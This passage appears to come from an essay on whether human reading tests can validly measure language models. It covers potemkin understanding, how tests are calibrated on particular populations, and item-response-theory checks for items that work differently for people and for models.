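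Models and people share some difficulties. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) re-examined a study in which models had seemed worse than people at understanding simple English sentences. They argue that its design overestimated people and underestimated models. Both groups had particular trouble with questions about actions that may be mutual, such as kissing. If one person kisses another, it is often unclear whether to say that the second kissed the first, so these errors may be due more to ambiguous questions than to poor comprehension.

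Asking a model which items people find hard doesn't replace collecting human answers. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 predicted difficulty best on a large reading and writing test, while the more capable GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than students found them.

### Why a test for people may not work for models

Examiners can test a whole ability with a few questions because they know how pupils go wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a formal condition. They describe a way of understanding a concept as a function f that says which examples are correct, with f* as the right one. People's possible understandings, right and wrong, form a set F. A group of questions S is a "keystone" if nobody can answer all of it correctly while misunderstanding the concept:

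if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The condition covers only the misunderstandings that people have. If models can misunderstand a concept in other ways, a model may answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong about the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts, such as rhyme schemes and ideas from game theory. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that required it to produce an example and misclassified about 27% of the examples it was given. Guessing would misclassify half. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to write one.

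The experiment assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. Many teachers would dispute this, since a pupil may be able to recite the definition of a sonnet but not write one. The study also tests understanding of concepts rather than passages. A reading version would take items that a model had answered correctly and add the questions that examiners leave out as too obvious. Dunietz and colleagues did something close to this with two RACE stories. People would also need to answer the same questions, to show that those who get the exam item right know the obvious facts.

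In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. Test makers choose and calibrate items on a particular population, and the meaning of a score depends on that calibration. A similar score from a different kind of test-taker may have another cause. On a personality questionnaire, for example, someone who gives the same answer to every question gets a middling score, because agreement counts towards a trait on some questions and against it on others. Some models answer this way, so their average scores resemble those of humans but don't measure personality.

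The argument is stronger for personality tests than for reading tests. Whether a model chooses the option that the passage supports is useful to know regardless of how people answer. Calibration matters for wider conclusions, such as that a model with a student's score on RACE can read as well as that student. Even for people, inferring reading ability from a RACE score would need data from the students who took the exams, which RACE lacks.

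### Checking whether items work the same way

Testers have a standard way to find out whether an item measures the same thing in two groups. It relies on item response theory, which gives each item a curve relating a test-taker's ability to the chance of a correct answer. In the form that NAEP uses for multiple-choice items, the probability for someone of ability θ is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

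In this equation, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. The guessing parameter c is the chance of success for someone whose ability is far too low for the item. The equation is the earlier formula, score = k + (1 − k)g, with c in place of g and k rising smoothly with ability. If c = 0.25, a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly.

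If an item works the same way for people and models, one curve should fit both. Testers call this measurement invariance, which means that once ability is known, group membership doesn't help predict the answer. Where it fails, the item shows differential item functioning, which *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines as a systematic difference in the chance of success between groups of equal ability. The Penny Black item about who thought of stamps probably has this fault, because models are more likely than pupils to know about Rowland Hill, which makes c higher for models.

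To check an item, a tester estimates each test-taker's ability from the other items and fits a logistic regression:

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, ability predicts success in the same way in both groups. If only β₂ differs from zero, the item is easier or harder for models at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the item separates strong from weak solvers better in one group than the other, as many Cambridge items seem to. Suppose that, among solvers of equal ability, 55% of people and 90% of models know who thought of stamps. The log odds are 0.2 and 2.2, so β₂ is about 2, a very large difference.

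Researchers have already used such checks to compare models' answers across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that an average of 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty between English and another language for models of equal ability. The average for MMLU was 31.8%. If translation alone changes the difficulty of this many items, switching from people to models could easily affect as many.

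*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics question that 87% of first-year students answered correctly and GPT-5.2 got wrong in 97% of its attempts. The researchers attribute the model's errors to the wording of the English translation. The model's answers therefore mainly reflected the effect of one phrase, although the item did measure some understanding of physics in the students.

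The regression estimates ability from the test itself, so it detects only items that differ from the rest. If prior knowledge and shortcuts raised models' scores equally on every RACE item, the models would appear to have more ability, and the regression would flag none of the items. A tester therefore needs anchor items, meaning items with independent reason to think they work alike in both groups. Items about invented people and places would be good candidates, because neither group can answer them without the passage.

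The check also needs people and models whose abilities overlap. The best current models miss so few RACE items that their answers hardly vary, so a tester would have to use smaller models or write harder items. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) used item response theory to compare 11 models with students on NAEP items. Such a comparison assumes that the items work the same way for models and students, which is the assumption in question.

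The main obstacle is that the regression requires each person's answers to many items, and the public NAEP and Cambridge data contain only totals. Berzak and colleagues released their human data for OneStopQA, but their online participants answered only four test items each, far too few to estimate anyone's ability. Exam boards have complete records of candidates' answers and could run the check by giving their old reading papers to a large and varied set of models.
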